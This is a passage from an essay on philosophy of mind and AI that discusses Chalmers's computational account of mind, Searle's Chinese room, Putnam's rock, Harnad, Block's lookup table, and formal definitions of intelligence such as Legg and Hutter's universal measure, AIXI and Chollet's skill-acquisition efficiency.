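Chalmers himself allows that experience may have an important role in cognition. Some evidence for this comes from patients who have lost awareness of part of what their brains process. People with blindsight, which usually follows damage to the visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. They often guess well about objects there when experimenters make them guess, but they do not act on the information unprompted, and they bump into things. Patients with severe amnesia can still respond faster to something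 they have encountered before, but they cannot connect it with anything else they remember, and they need constant care. Baetu quotes the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz's conclusion that none of these patients can live by unconscious processing alone. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache hold that consciousness is necessary for keeping information in mind, combining mental operations in new ways and starting intentional actions without prompting. Any account of human intelligence would include these abilities.

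Rapaport uses a thought experiment to suggest a similar role for experience. A driver who sees a red light can decide whether to stop or drive on. If infrared light could also affect his behaviour without his experiencing it, he would react with no opportunity to choose otherwise. Rapaport proposes that experience may be what makes a voluntary response possible.

These cases do not prove that experience produces the abilities the patients have lost. As Baetu points out, the patients differ from other people in having brain damage, which may cause the loss of awareness and the loss of ability separately. To show that awareness itself matters, an experimenter would have to change it while leaving everything else alone, and the studies of these patients do not do that. Nor does the fact that one person can do something without awareness show that awareness plays no part when other people do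 it. Another process may be compensating, as sometimes happens when geneticists disable a gene and see no effect because a second gene has taken over its function.

Jackson's original theory would have prevented his argument from extending to intelligence. In 1982 he held that brain processes cause qualia but that qualia have no physical effects. If so, the look of red does not influence what Mary writes in her notebook or any move Nora makes, and a description of intelligent behaviour loses nothing by omitting it. The knowledge argument is also compatible with theories in which experience has effects, such as Descartes's dualism, which holds that mind and body act on each other. A critic who wants to extend the argument to intelligence as an ability needs a theory of this kind.

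The most defensible version of the argument is therefore conditional. If experience contributes to intelligence, a gap in describing experience might also be a gap in describing intelligence, depending on what experience contributes. If it holds information in mind and makes it available for choice, a formal description could state this role exactly. A machine might then fill the role, either by having experiences or in some other way, as the second gene does. Rapaport expects something like this, since he believes that qualia exist and that suitably programmed computers could have them. Nora's description would still not convey the grandmaster's experience to her, but it would include everything that the experience contributes to his chess.

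The gap would extend to the ability itself only if experience had effects that no formal description could specify. A program would then fail at something a conscious thinker can do, a possibility that Xu, Zhan and Ren leave open. To turn this possibility into an objection, a critic would have to find something that people can do because of what an experience is like, and show that no account of causes and effects could have predicted it.

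## The reply that intelligence is a matter of function

The defence of complete description succeeds if running a program can produce real intelligence, as it can produce a real chess game. A defender need not also claim that the program could convey anyone's experience to a reader. David Chalmers worked out a detailed case for this view in 1993, though he did not publish all of it until much later. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012) defends the thesis of computational sufficiency, that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. It also defends the thesis of computational explanation, that computation provides a general framework for explaining thought and behaviour.

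### When a physical system implements a computation

Both theses need an exact account of when a physical system runs a computation. Turing's clicking wheel illustrates Chalmers's definition. The wheel has three positions and its lever has two settings, so it needs six rules, each giving the next position and the state of the lamp. To find out whether another device implements the same rules, we sort its physical states into three groups, one for each position, and match its inputs to the lever settings and its outputs to the states of the lamp. Each group contains many physical states, since the device may be warm or cold, dusty or clean. The device implements the rules if being in any state from a given group and receiving a given input reliably causes it to enter the group that the matching rule specifies and to give the right output. A small electronic circuit could meet this condition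 as well as a wheel could.

Computer scientists call such a machine a finite-state automaton. Its states are labels with no internal structure, which suits a wheel but not a brain with billions of interacting parts. Chalmers therefore uses a combinatorial-state automaton, whose overall state is a list of values, one for each part. The rules determine each part's next value from the whole list and the inputs. To implement this automaton, a system must have a separate component for every item on the list, and the components must affect one another as the rules specify. A finite automaton of this kind can compute only what an ordinary finite-state automaton can, but its description also specifies how the system works inside.

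Very few objects satisfy such a description. A computation with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible overall states, and its rules specify what must follow each one. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would obey all the rules at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He accepts that every object implements some trivial computation, such as one with a single state, and that his desktop machine implements many computations at once. But whether a given object implements a given complex computation is still a matter of fact.

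### Why thinking might differ from digestion

Chalmers calls the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another, regardless of what they are made of, its *causal topology*. A property is an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves this pattern. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, or replacing a small part with a different one that does the same job, such as swapping a mechanical link in a telephone exchange for an electrical one.

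Most properties do not survive all such changes. An aeroplane parked on the ground can keep its causal topology, but it isn't flying. If someone gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, it would eventually stop breaking down food. Digestion implements some computation, as every physical process does, but a computer could implement the same computation without digesting anything. The computation is therefore not what makes the process digestion.

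Chalmers argues that most mental properties, in contrast, are organisational invariants. He classes learning and perception as functional, following the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis, who analysed mental states by their causal roles. Two systems with the same causal topology contain the same causal roles, so they share these properties. Knowledge needs a qualification because it also depends on the world. Nobody can know that it is raining when it is dry, so causal topology supplies only the brain's contribution to knowledge.

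The qualities of experience need another argument, since Chalmers does not think that causal roles define them. Suppose that a brain and a silicon system have the same causal topology but different experiences. Engineers could in principle turn the brain into the silicon system by replacing neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input in the same way. Two systems in the series would differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences. Suppose the engineers now install the second system's silicon circuit in the first, beside the matching neural circuit, with a switch between them. By hypothesis, flipping the switch changes what the person experiences, perhaps from red to blue. But the organisation stays the same, so the person cannot react to the change in any way. Someone could flip the switch back and forth so that the colours "dance", and the person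 would never notice. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences.

On his view, a machine running the right program would see red as we do, but he does not conclude that describing its organisation explains its experiences. In a note he added in 2011, he specifies that the right computation guarantees a mind by the laws of nature, not by logic, so his zombies remain conceivable.

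### From organisation to computation

Chalmers connects organisation with computation by describing any pattern of interaction among parts as a combinatorial-state automaton. The automaton specifies the parts, the states of each part that make a difference to the others, and the rules by which they affect one another. Anything that implements it has the original causal topology. If mental properties depend only on that topology, then implementing the automaton is enough for having them, which is the thesis of computational sufficiency. The thesis of computational explanation follows in a similar way. If a system behaves as it does because of its causal organisation, and the automaton specifies that organisation, then the automaton can explain the behaviour. On this view, the chemistry of a neuron matters only because it determines how the neuron affects other neurons.

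Each part must have a finite list of states, but many quantities in a brain vary continuously. Chalmers answers that a step-by-step model can approximate a continuous process as closely as anyone wants. Brains are also noisy, so thinking is unlikely to depend on the tenth decimal place of any quantity. The model might not do exactly what a person does on a given occasion, but it would do something that person might have done if the noise had been slightly different. It would therefore reproduce the person's abilities.

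Chalmers lists some discoveries that would refute him, all of which he considers unlikely. The laws of physics might be uncomputable in a way that affects thought, our abilities might depend on infinitely precise quantities, or thinking might involve a non-physical substance whose workings no program could match. His confidence about physics rests on something close to the physical Church–Turing thesis, which remains open. His other assumptions are modest. He does not assume that brains follow explicit rules or, as Newell and Simon did, that the basic units of the computation are symbols that stand for things.

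### Emulating a brain

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses a related argument to show that people could build human-level artificial intelligence. To emulate a system is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. By "AI" he means an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human. The argument, slightly reworded, runs:

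1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something stops us from using our abilities.

"Before long" means within centuries, and the exception covers disasters as well as a decision not to build such systems. To support step 1, Chalmers points out that every organ of the body seems to consist of parts that behave and interact according to laws. Step 2 again relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis.

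Critics reject different steps. Lucas thinks that humans are more than machines, so he denies step 1. Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus deny that a computational machine could ever emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that the artificial system need not be an ordinary computer. If brains exploit some uncomputable quantum process, as Penrose suspects, engineers might build a device that exploits it too, perhaps even without being able to calculate what it would do. With this reply, one can still predict that people can build intelligent machines, but can no longer claim that a program could capture intelligence.

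Searle and the American philosopher Ned Block deny step 3, because a perfect emulation might still lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers disagrees with them, but in this paper he avoids the dispute by stipulating that intelligence is measured entirely by behaviour and dispositions to behave. He counts only a system's physical outputs as behaviour. He argues that a machine with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was really conscious or intelligent.

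The stipulation is reasonable for predicting the effects of technology. It cannot refute Searle and Block, because it leaves open whether an emulation would *be* intelligent in any richer sense. A successful emulation also might not explain anything. Chalmers himself says in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to commentators, that brute-force copying of a brain might produce human-level AI without much theoretical understanding of it.

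### The Chinese room

Searle's 1980 paper disputed claims about programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about simple stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man's hamburger arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Schank's programs could answer that the man had not eaten the hamburger, although this is not in the story.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he passes back the ones the rules prescribe. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives are a story and some questions about it, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. By following the rules, he is running a computer program, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the program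 doesn't understand Chinese either, since it has nothing that he lacks. He thinks the same would be true of any other program.

Many people reply that the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle finds it hard to believe that a man and some bits of paper could together understand anything. He also changes the example so that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside the man, who still doesn't understand Chinese.

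The revised example does not settle the matter, because one person might carry out two sets of mental processes. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the AI pioneer John McCarthy calls the man Mr. Hyde and the memorised process Dr. Jekyll. He agrees that Hyde understands no Chinese but holds that Jekyll does, if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. Chalmers describes two computational systems in one physical space. The man need not share the other system's thoughts, just as he would not share those of an ant that crawled into his skull.

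Suppose the symbols encode chess positions, and the man has memorised an excellent program without knowing that it has anything to do with chess. He beats every visitor and doesn't realise he has won, yet something in the room is clearly good at chess. So an ability can belong to a process that a person carries out even when the person is unaware of it. To resist the same conclusion about Chinese, Searle has to say that understanding is more than the ability to use the language, and he does. He argues that a native English speaker knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the memorised system contains only rules for which squiggle follows which.

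According to another common reply, the program would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols had some connection with real hamburgers. Searle answers that this concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he does not know this. This version has the same weakness as the original. His ignorance of these connections does not show that they make no difference to what the robot understands. But Searle is right that anyone who relies on these connections can no longer claim that a program by itself is enough for understanding.

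In another version, the program simulates every nerve impulse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in an enormous system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Answers in Chinese come out at the end, but neither the man nor the pipes understand them. Searle holds that the system copies the formal pattern of the brain's activity but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

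Chalmers thinks Searle has confused programs with their implementations. A program is an abstract object and causes nothing, but a machine that runs it is a physical system in which voltages affect one another much as neurons do. Such a machine can share causal organisation with a brain. To make this plausible for the room, Chalmers again proceeds by small steps. He imagines replacing each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny demon that does the neuron's job, then letting one demon take over the work of two neighbours, until a single demon does everything by changing marks on paper. Understanding does not seem to disappear suddenly at any stage, and we should never expect it to belong to a demon.

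Both philosophers accept that brains cause understanding, and Searle agrees that a machine could think, since he regards brains as machines. He also allows that Martians with a different chemistry might have minds. But Chalmers thinks the right pattern of causes is enough, while Searle thinks the pattern must occur in something with the same causal powers as a brain. Searle does not say what those powers are, so nobody could use his account to decide whether a new kind of machine understands. Still, the Chinese room does show that a system can give good answers and run a suitable program without obviously understanding anything, so those who think it understands need an argument.

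### Walls, rocks and observers

Searle later decided that he had conceded too much in the Chinese room argument by taking for granted that a computer runs a program. In his address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he denied that running a program is a physical fact about the computer. Engineers can build computers from levers, water pipes or silicon, because anything can serve as a 0 or a 1 if someone treats it that way. He inferred that, on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall had the same structure as the program. A large enough wall would be running every program, including any program in the brain.

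Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that almost any physical system implements every finite-state automaton. For example, we can match a rock's states to those of the clicking wheel. Left alone, the wheel goes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. The rock is never in exactly the same state twice, because it warms up and its atoms move. We can call its states in six successive seconds *a* to *f*. If we count *a* and *d* as position 1, *b* and *e* as position 2, and *c* and *f* as position 3, the rock has gone through the same sequence as the wheel. We could match the rock's states to a sequence of states in a mind in the same way.

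Chalmers objects that this records only what happened in those six seconds. An implementation must also satisfy counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. It has to satisfy every rule in the table, including those that never come into play. If someone had pressed the lever, the wheel would have stayed where it was, but the rock has nothing that would have played the part of the lever. There is also no reason to think that a rock in state *a* would reliably have gone on to a state in the second group if the day had been colder.

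This answers Putnam's original argument but not every version of it. Chalmers grants that Putnam could repair the argument for automata without inputs, but concludes that such automata are too simple to describe minds. This is one reason he requires many separate parts that affect one another, so his answer depends on his whole definition and not only on counterfactuals. The philosopher Egan (2012) objects that the models cognitive scientists actually build typically fail to meet Chalmers's conditions. She agrees that strange implementations in rocks and walls do not make computational explanation trivial, but thinks we can see why only by considering how a creature uses the computation.

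Searle accepts that a tighter definition of computation, one that requires causal relations among program states, could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs a program, but he thinks a deeper problem would remain. He argues that computation is not a physical feature of an object, as mass is. Observers assign it, much as an object is a chair only for people who use it as one. He allows that scientists might discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a running program, but he thinks that calling the pattern a computation would still add an interpretation from outside.

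With this concession, Searle grants nearly everything Chalmers's argument requires. The argument requires brains and machines to share a pattern of causes and effects, and that pattern exists whether or not anyone describes it as a computation. If Searle wants to reserve the word "computation" for processes that someone interprets, Chalmers can restate his theses in terms of causal organisation.

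Searle also argues that such a pattern explains nothing. A word processor simulates a typewriter very well, he says, but nobody thinks that typewriters work by running word-processing programs. He is right about typewriters, but the example does not fit Chalmers's theory. A word processor produces the same letters by quite different internal steps, so the two machines do not share the fine-grained causal organisation that Chalmers requires for an explanation.

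### Harnad's comparison with flying

In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, Harnad (2012), who posed the symbol grounding problem, accepts Chalmers's thesis that a computational model could fully explain how thinking works, because such models can explain almost any causal system. He rejects Chalmers's other thesis, seeing no reason to conclude that running the model produces thinking. Nothing in a simulated solar system moves or exerts the gravity of a planet, and the equation *x*² + *y*² = *r*² describes a circle perfectly but is not round. Even a simulated heart that matches every cause and effect in a real one cannot pump blood, as an artificial heart can.

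Chalmers agrees about all such cases but thinks minds are different. Harnad replies that they only seem different because thinking, unlike motion, is invisible to everyone except the thinker. Anyone can see that a simulated heart pumps no blood, but nobody can look inside a simulated mind and see that it isn't thinking. Harnad believes thinking always feels like something, and suggests that feeling may depend on particular physical processes, as heat does, though not necessarily on the biology of neurons.

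Harnad therefore rejects the argument about dancing colours. Chalmers stipulates that the switch changes nothing in the person's behaviour, so the person will report feeling the same in both positions. Harnad replies that this report follows from the stipulation and cannot show that the feeling stays the same. As far as the argument shows, each flip of the switch might turn all experience off or on while the voice continues to say "I am feeling". Searle similarly imagined surgeons gradually replacing a patient's neurons with silicon. The patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers answers that this wish has nowhere to occur in the system, because the organisation never changes. That answer assumes that a wish is part of the organisation, which is roughly what Searle and Harnad deny.

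Harnad is right that the argument about dancing colours relies on a debatable assumption about noticing. But he shows only that feeling might be like heat. His alternative also has trouble explaining feeling, as he admits. Even if we found the right physical process, we would not know what feeling contributes to behaviour beyond all the other causes.

His objection is much weaker against the claim about intelligence as an ability. Harnad proposes a demanding test, in which a robot must do everything a human can do in the world, not just converse, for a lifetime. He says that whatever passed this test would fully explain our ability to behave as we do, whether it worked by computation or by secretions. He doubts that computation alone would be enough. The robot would need real sensors and limbs, and he suspects that we cannot separate the rest of the brain from sensing and moving, any more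 than we could run most of a heart as a program and attach a small pump to it. But he treats this as an empirical question. A robot with a computer for a brain could prove him wrong about the ability, although it would not affect his view of feeling.

### Block's table of conversations

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Block used an example to attack the idea that intelligence consists in behaviour. Programmers list every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time a person types a message, a machine searches the list for a conversation that matches everything typed so far, and prints the next line. For that hour, the machine converses as well as its programmers could have done. But it only looks things up, and Block concluded that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

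Nobody could build such a table. If a message has 20 words, each from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible messages. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so a table that used one atom to store the reply to each possible opening message would need ten billion Earths. The reply to a second message may depend on the first, so the table would need 10¹²⁰ entries to cover every pair of messages.

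Most of these messages are nonsense, but the programmers cannot ignore them, because the person at the keyboard may type nonsense and a sensible partner would ask what it meant. Even if everybody wrote sensibly, the table would soon become too large. If ten words on average could reasonably come next at each point, there would be 10²⁰ possible messages of 20 words and 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of three such messages.

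The table is too large to exist, but it is still a counterexample to a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour. A definition should give the right answer for imaginary cases too, and most people would not call a search through stored lines intelligent, however long the list. The table's size does matter when we use behaviour as evidence of intelligence, because anything small enough to exist that converses well on every subject for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

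Block's machine is compatible with the view that formal description can capture intelligence, although some readers take it to show the opposite. We can state exactly how the table works, and we can do the same for a program that analyses each question, keeps track of the subject and draws inferences. Descriptions of the two would differ greatly in their inner processes, even if the inputs and outputs were identical. Anyone who denies that the table is intelligent because of how it produces its replies is therefore relying on a difference that a formal description can express.

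Chalmers cites Block's tables for this reason. He thinks the Turing test is a weak basis for artificial intelligence because a system without a mind might behave in the right way. He therefore bases his theory on causal organisation. The stipulation in his 2010 paper is less demanding. If we measure intelligence only by outputs and dispositions to produce them, Block's table would be as intelligent as the people it imitates. A defender of complete description should therefore rely on Chalmers's account of organisation and treat the stipulation as a convenience for one argument.

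### Whether the reply wins by definition

If "intelligence" just means a functional property, then a complete account of how a system functions includes its intelligence by definition. Critics may feel they have lost the argument only because of how someone chose to use a word. Searle makes a similar complaint about people who say that future engineers will build devices with whatever causes understanding. He does not object to the prediction, but says it makes artificial intelligence trivial by redefining it as anything that artificially produces thought. The original claim, that thinking consists in computation, was interesting because it could be false.

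A critic can accept the functional definition and still ask whether an intelligent machine understands anything, which reopens the old disagreement. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers says the argument of his 2010 paper still works if we equate intelligence with understanding, because emulating a brain would give us a machine with human-level understanding. This holds only if step 3 is true when "intelligence" means understanding, and Searle's man with the water pipes was meant to show that it is false. Defining intelligence by behaviour no longer helps, so Chalmers has to return to his argument that minds depend only on organisation. That argument is strong for abilities but open to Harnad's objection when applied to feeling.

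Still, the functional definition fits how we ordinarily judge the intelligence of chess players, doctors and students, which is by what they can do and how they do it. Much of what we call understanding is also functional. Someone who understands a story can answer unexpected questions about it, notice contradictions, translate it and say how it would change if the hamburger had been good. If a machine could do all this by processes organised like ours, a critic who denied that it understood would have to say what was missing. One clear answer is experience, but that turns the objection into the one about colour and requires the further premise that understanding depends on experience. Another is reference to real things, which a robot's connections with the world might supply. Searle's own answer is the causal powers of a brain, but this will be hard to assess until someone identifies a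 power that matters to understanding and that no organisation of other materials could provide.

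## Mathematical definitions of intelligence

If intelligence is a functional property, it should be possible to specify which one. The best-known attempt is a single equation from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Legg and Hutter collected experts' informal definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that statement mathematically.

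### A score across all computable environments

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent answers with an action. In one of their examples, two coins fall in each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess brings a reward of 1. With fair coins the best plan is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess. An agent's score is:

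Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

The agent π (pi) is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions. The environment μ (mu) is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The set E contains every environment whose probabilities a Turing machine could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so the coin game would need prizes that shrink over time. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. The sign Σ means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

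K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A very short program can print a string of a trillion zeros with a loop, but most irregular strings of that length have no program much shorter than themselves. Each extra bit in the program halves the environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. The weights add up to no more than 1, which keeps every score between 0 and 1.

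Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *k*, but its fifth value is 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, so a preference for simplicity is already part of what these tests measure as intelligence.

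The resulting ranking is sensible for simple cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it excels in one environment and fails in nearly all others. A basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well would score higher.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The equation also determines how an agent with the highest possible score would act. Hutter had defined this agent earlier and named it AIXI. It starts by giving every computable environment the weight 2^(−K), then shifts weight towards the environments that predicted its observations. Before each action, it considers every possible future in every environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

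Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. Computing the Kolmogorov complexity K would require knowing which short programs produce the right output and which run for ever, and no Turing machine can decide that in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable. A program can approach the true score, but there is no general way to tell how close it is. Even if K were known, weighing every possible future would be impractically slow.

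Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test, and compare intelligence with randomness. An infinite sequence is random if it has no pattern that would allow compression, and no finite set of tests can establish that. If mathematicians defined randomness by a fixed set of tests, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Practical tests can still approximate the ideal. José Hernández-Orallo's C-test replaces K with a computable measure that also accounts for running time. People taking the test continue sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m).

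The reply is fair, but it limits what the equation captures. AIXI is an exact formal description of an agent, but no computer can run it, so it doesn't reproduce anyone's abilities. It also has unlimited time and memory, whereas Newell and Simon thought intelligence lay in choosing well when both are limited. Legg and Hutter deny that limited resources belong in the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not lead us to call it more intelligent than the person.

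### How the reference language can reverse a ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore fix a universal Turing machine, called the reference machine, that serves as the language. A toy example with invented numbers shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, A and B.

| Environment | K in first language | Weight | K in second language | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
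|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.031 | 5 | 0.031 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

In the first language, A scores 0.256 and B scores 0.216, so A is more intelligent. In the second, A scores 0.169 and B scores 0.291, so B is more intelligent, even though the agents and the rewards they earn are the same.

A well-known theorem shows that changing universal machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, because any such machine can run a translation program for any other. This hardly matters for a very long string, but the score uses 2^(−K), so a single bit doubles or halves a weight. No length in the table changes by more than one bit, but a 100-bit translation program could change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but expected little effect on highly intelligent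 agents if the reference machine was simple.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that, unless the choice of machine is restricted, it can change an agent's score by almost the full range of the scale. Suppose that in one environment, an agent whose first action is the one AIXI would take never gets any reward again, while an agent that takes any other first action gets the maximum reward for ever. The definition of a universal set of weights allows this environment to have 99.9 per cent of the total weight. AIXI would then score at most 0.001, while any agent that began differently would score at least 0.999. The paper also shows that any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, can come as close as we like to the top score under some choice of weights.

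AIXI can also fail by its own standard. Someone could build it with weights that make it nearly certain that departing from some routine will end all reward. As long as the routine yields moderately high reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never discovers that this belief is wrong.

These weights are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the machines that produce them unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the calculation has no stable solution. We could require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. A decade later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a related theory for several agents that learn together,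 and still fixes one reference machine by assumption.

Other critics reject the preference for simplicity altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but not using Occam's razor to weight those environments.

The equation still gives every agent an exact score once someone has chosen a reference machine. But the results undermine the hope that mathematics alone would supply one scale for all agents, without anyone having to choose what matters.

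### Efficiency in acquiring skill

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks we cannot avoid the choice and should make it openly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he also objects to measuring performance alone, since developers can produce skill at a known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, given a system's built-in knowledge (its priors), its experience, and how far the tasks require it to go beyond that experience. Suppose two chess beginners start with the same knowledge, and one reaches club standard after 500 games while the other needs 5,000. They now play equally well, but on this definition the first is more intelligent with respect to chess.

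Chollet separates an intelligent system from the skill programs it produces. For example, a method for training networks to play games is an intelligent system, and a trained network for one game is a skill program. He uses program lengths to measure how far a test goes beyond the training. He starts with the shortest program that does as well as possible in training and counts the extra bits needed to turn it into a program good enough for the test. The *generalisation difficulty* is this number divided by the length of the shortest program that is good enough for the test. If that program is 200 bits long and 50 extra bits are needed, the difficulty is 0.25. If the training program already passes the test, the difficulty is zero because the test requires nothing new.

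These lengths also assume a fixed universal machine, so Chollet's definition still depends on the choice of reference language. But he makes the choice of tasks explicit by having whoever uses the definition assign each task a value. He calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective".

Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale because human intelligence is itself specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, though human bodies did not evolve for all of these activities, but nobody is fit for the surface of Venus. He recommends measuring machines against people on tasks that matter to people. He attempts this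 with his ARC puzzles, in which a solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

Chollet's definition and Legg and Hutter's can give different answers about whether a fast-learning child or a knowledgeable adult is more intelligent. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) uses separate quantities for the useful structure a system already has and its acquisition efficiency, which is the useful structure it gains per unit of energy it dissipates while learning. A trained system that has stopped learning has an acquisition efficiency of zero but can still be intelligent.

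### Whether the mechanism counts

Block's table of conversations, a counterexample to defining intelligence by behaviour, applies equally to Legg and Hutter's measure. Leike and Hutter prove that a lookup table can come as close as we like to the score of AIXI, which is the highest possible. The table stores what AIXI would do after every possible history up to some late point, then repeats one action forever. This barely lowers its score, because rewards after that point hardly affect the total. Nobody could work out all the entries, but the table exists as a mathematical object.

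Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it succeeds. They give Searle a similar answer, that understanding matters only if it affects performance. This position is reasonable for engineers who want powerful machines, but it does not answer Block's objection that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behavior.

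*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, April 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about Block's table. It defines *intelligence density* as the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce, divided by the length of the system's description. Outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to predict another. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 answers and takes about 700 bits, so its density is roughly 0.01. A table for numbers up to 100 has 10,000 answers and takes about 70,000 bits, so its density is only about 0.0002. A short multiplication program stays the same length however long the numbers are, so its density grows without limit as they get longer. In Choi's terms, the tables memorise multiplication, while the program knows it. A version of Block's table that covers conversations of 100 words has a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

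Choi's definition can also distinguish between two systems that give identical answers. An electronic circuit that adds numbers needs about twice as many parts to handle numbers twice as long, so its density stays constant. Choi says the circuit computes addition without knowing addition, while a general program for addition does know it.

Under this definition, however, a tiny program that repeats whatever someone types counts as knowing the domain of repetition, because it can produce endlessly many independent outputs and so its density grows without limit. Choi, who holds that intelligence is always relative to a domain, regards this result as correct. But then density cannot explain why mastering conversation takes more intelligence than echoing it. The definition still depends on a choice, now of a domain rather than of tasks.

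Choi also uses the distinction against Searle. There are infinitely many arithmetic questions in Chinese, so a finite rulebook that could answer all of them would need general rules, not just a list of answers. Searle could agree, since he denies that following rules, however general, amounts to understanding.

### Whose tasks and whose goals

Some definitions let the user choose the tasks. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) counts a system as intelligent with respect to a concept if a given set of judges can barely tell the system's examples of the concept from genuine ones. This becomes the Turing test when the concept is human replies in conversation and the judges are people, and the C-test when the judge accepts only the continuation that the simplest rule generates. The definition is very general, but most of what people want to know about intelligence depends on the choice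 of concepts and judges.

Goals are harder to add. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment sends the reward, as a trainer gives a dog food for doing a trick. Legg and Hutter concede that people judge internally whether something is good or bad, as when a hot object causes pain. They consider moving reward into the agent, but an agent that fully controlled its own reward could award itself the maximum. They say a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system, but they fold it into the environment for convenience. Chollet likewise assumes that a system aims to produce skilful programs and does not model why it should. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, points out that his definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals.

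*A Matter of Time* (2026) tries to fix Chollet's measure so that it works for living things. It divides the competence a system gains by the sum of the data, energy, development and time it uses, then multiplies the result by how well the system keeps itself viable in the process. A modest learner that maintains itself could therefore score higher than a much more capable machine that depends on people for its tasks and upkeep. Adding these inputs together requires deciding how much energy is equivalent to one training example. The viability term also doesn't explain where a system's goals come from, only how well the system maintains itself.

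### Constraints at several levels

A single quantity may not be enough to define intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) instead lists 23 constraints in eight groups. Bakshi began with 30 candidates and kept those that seemed necessary for any general intelligence, independent of the others, specific to one level of description, and supported by at least two research traditions. One is that a system's symbols must connect with the world, which is Harnad's symbol grounding problem.

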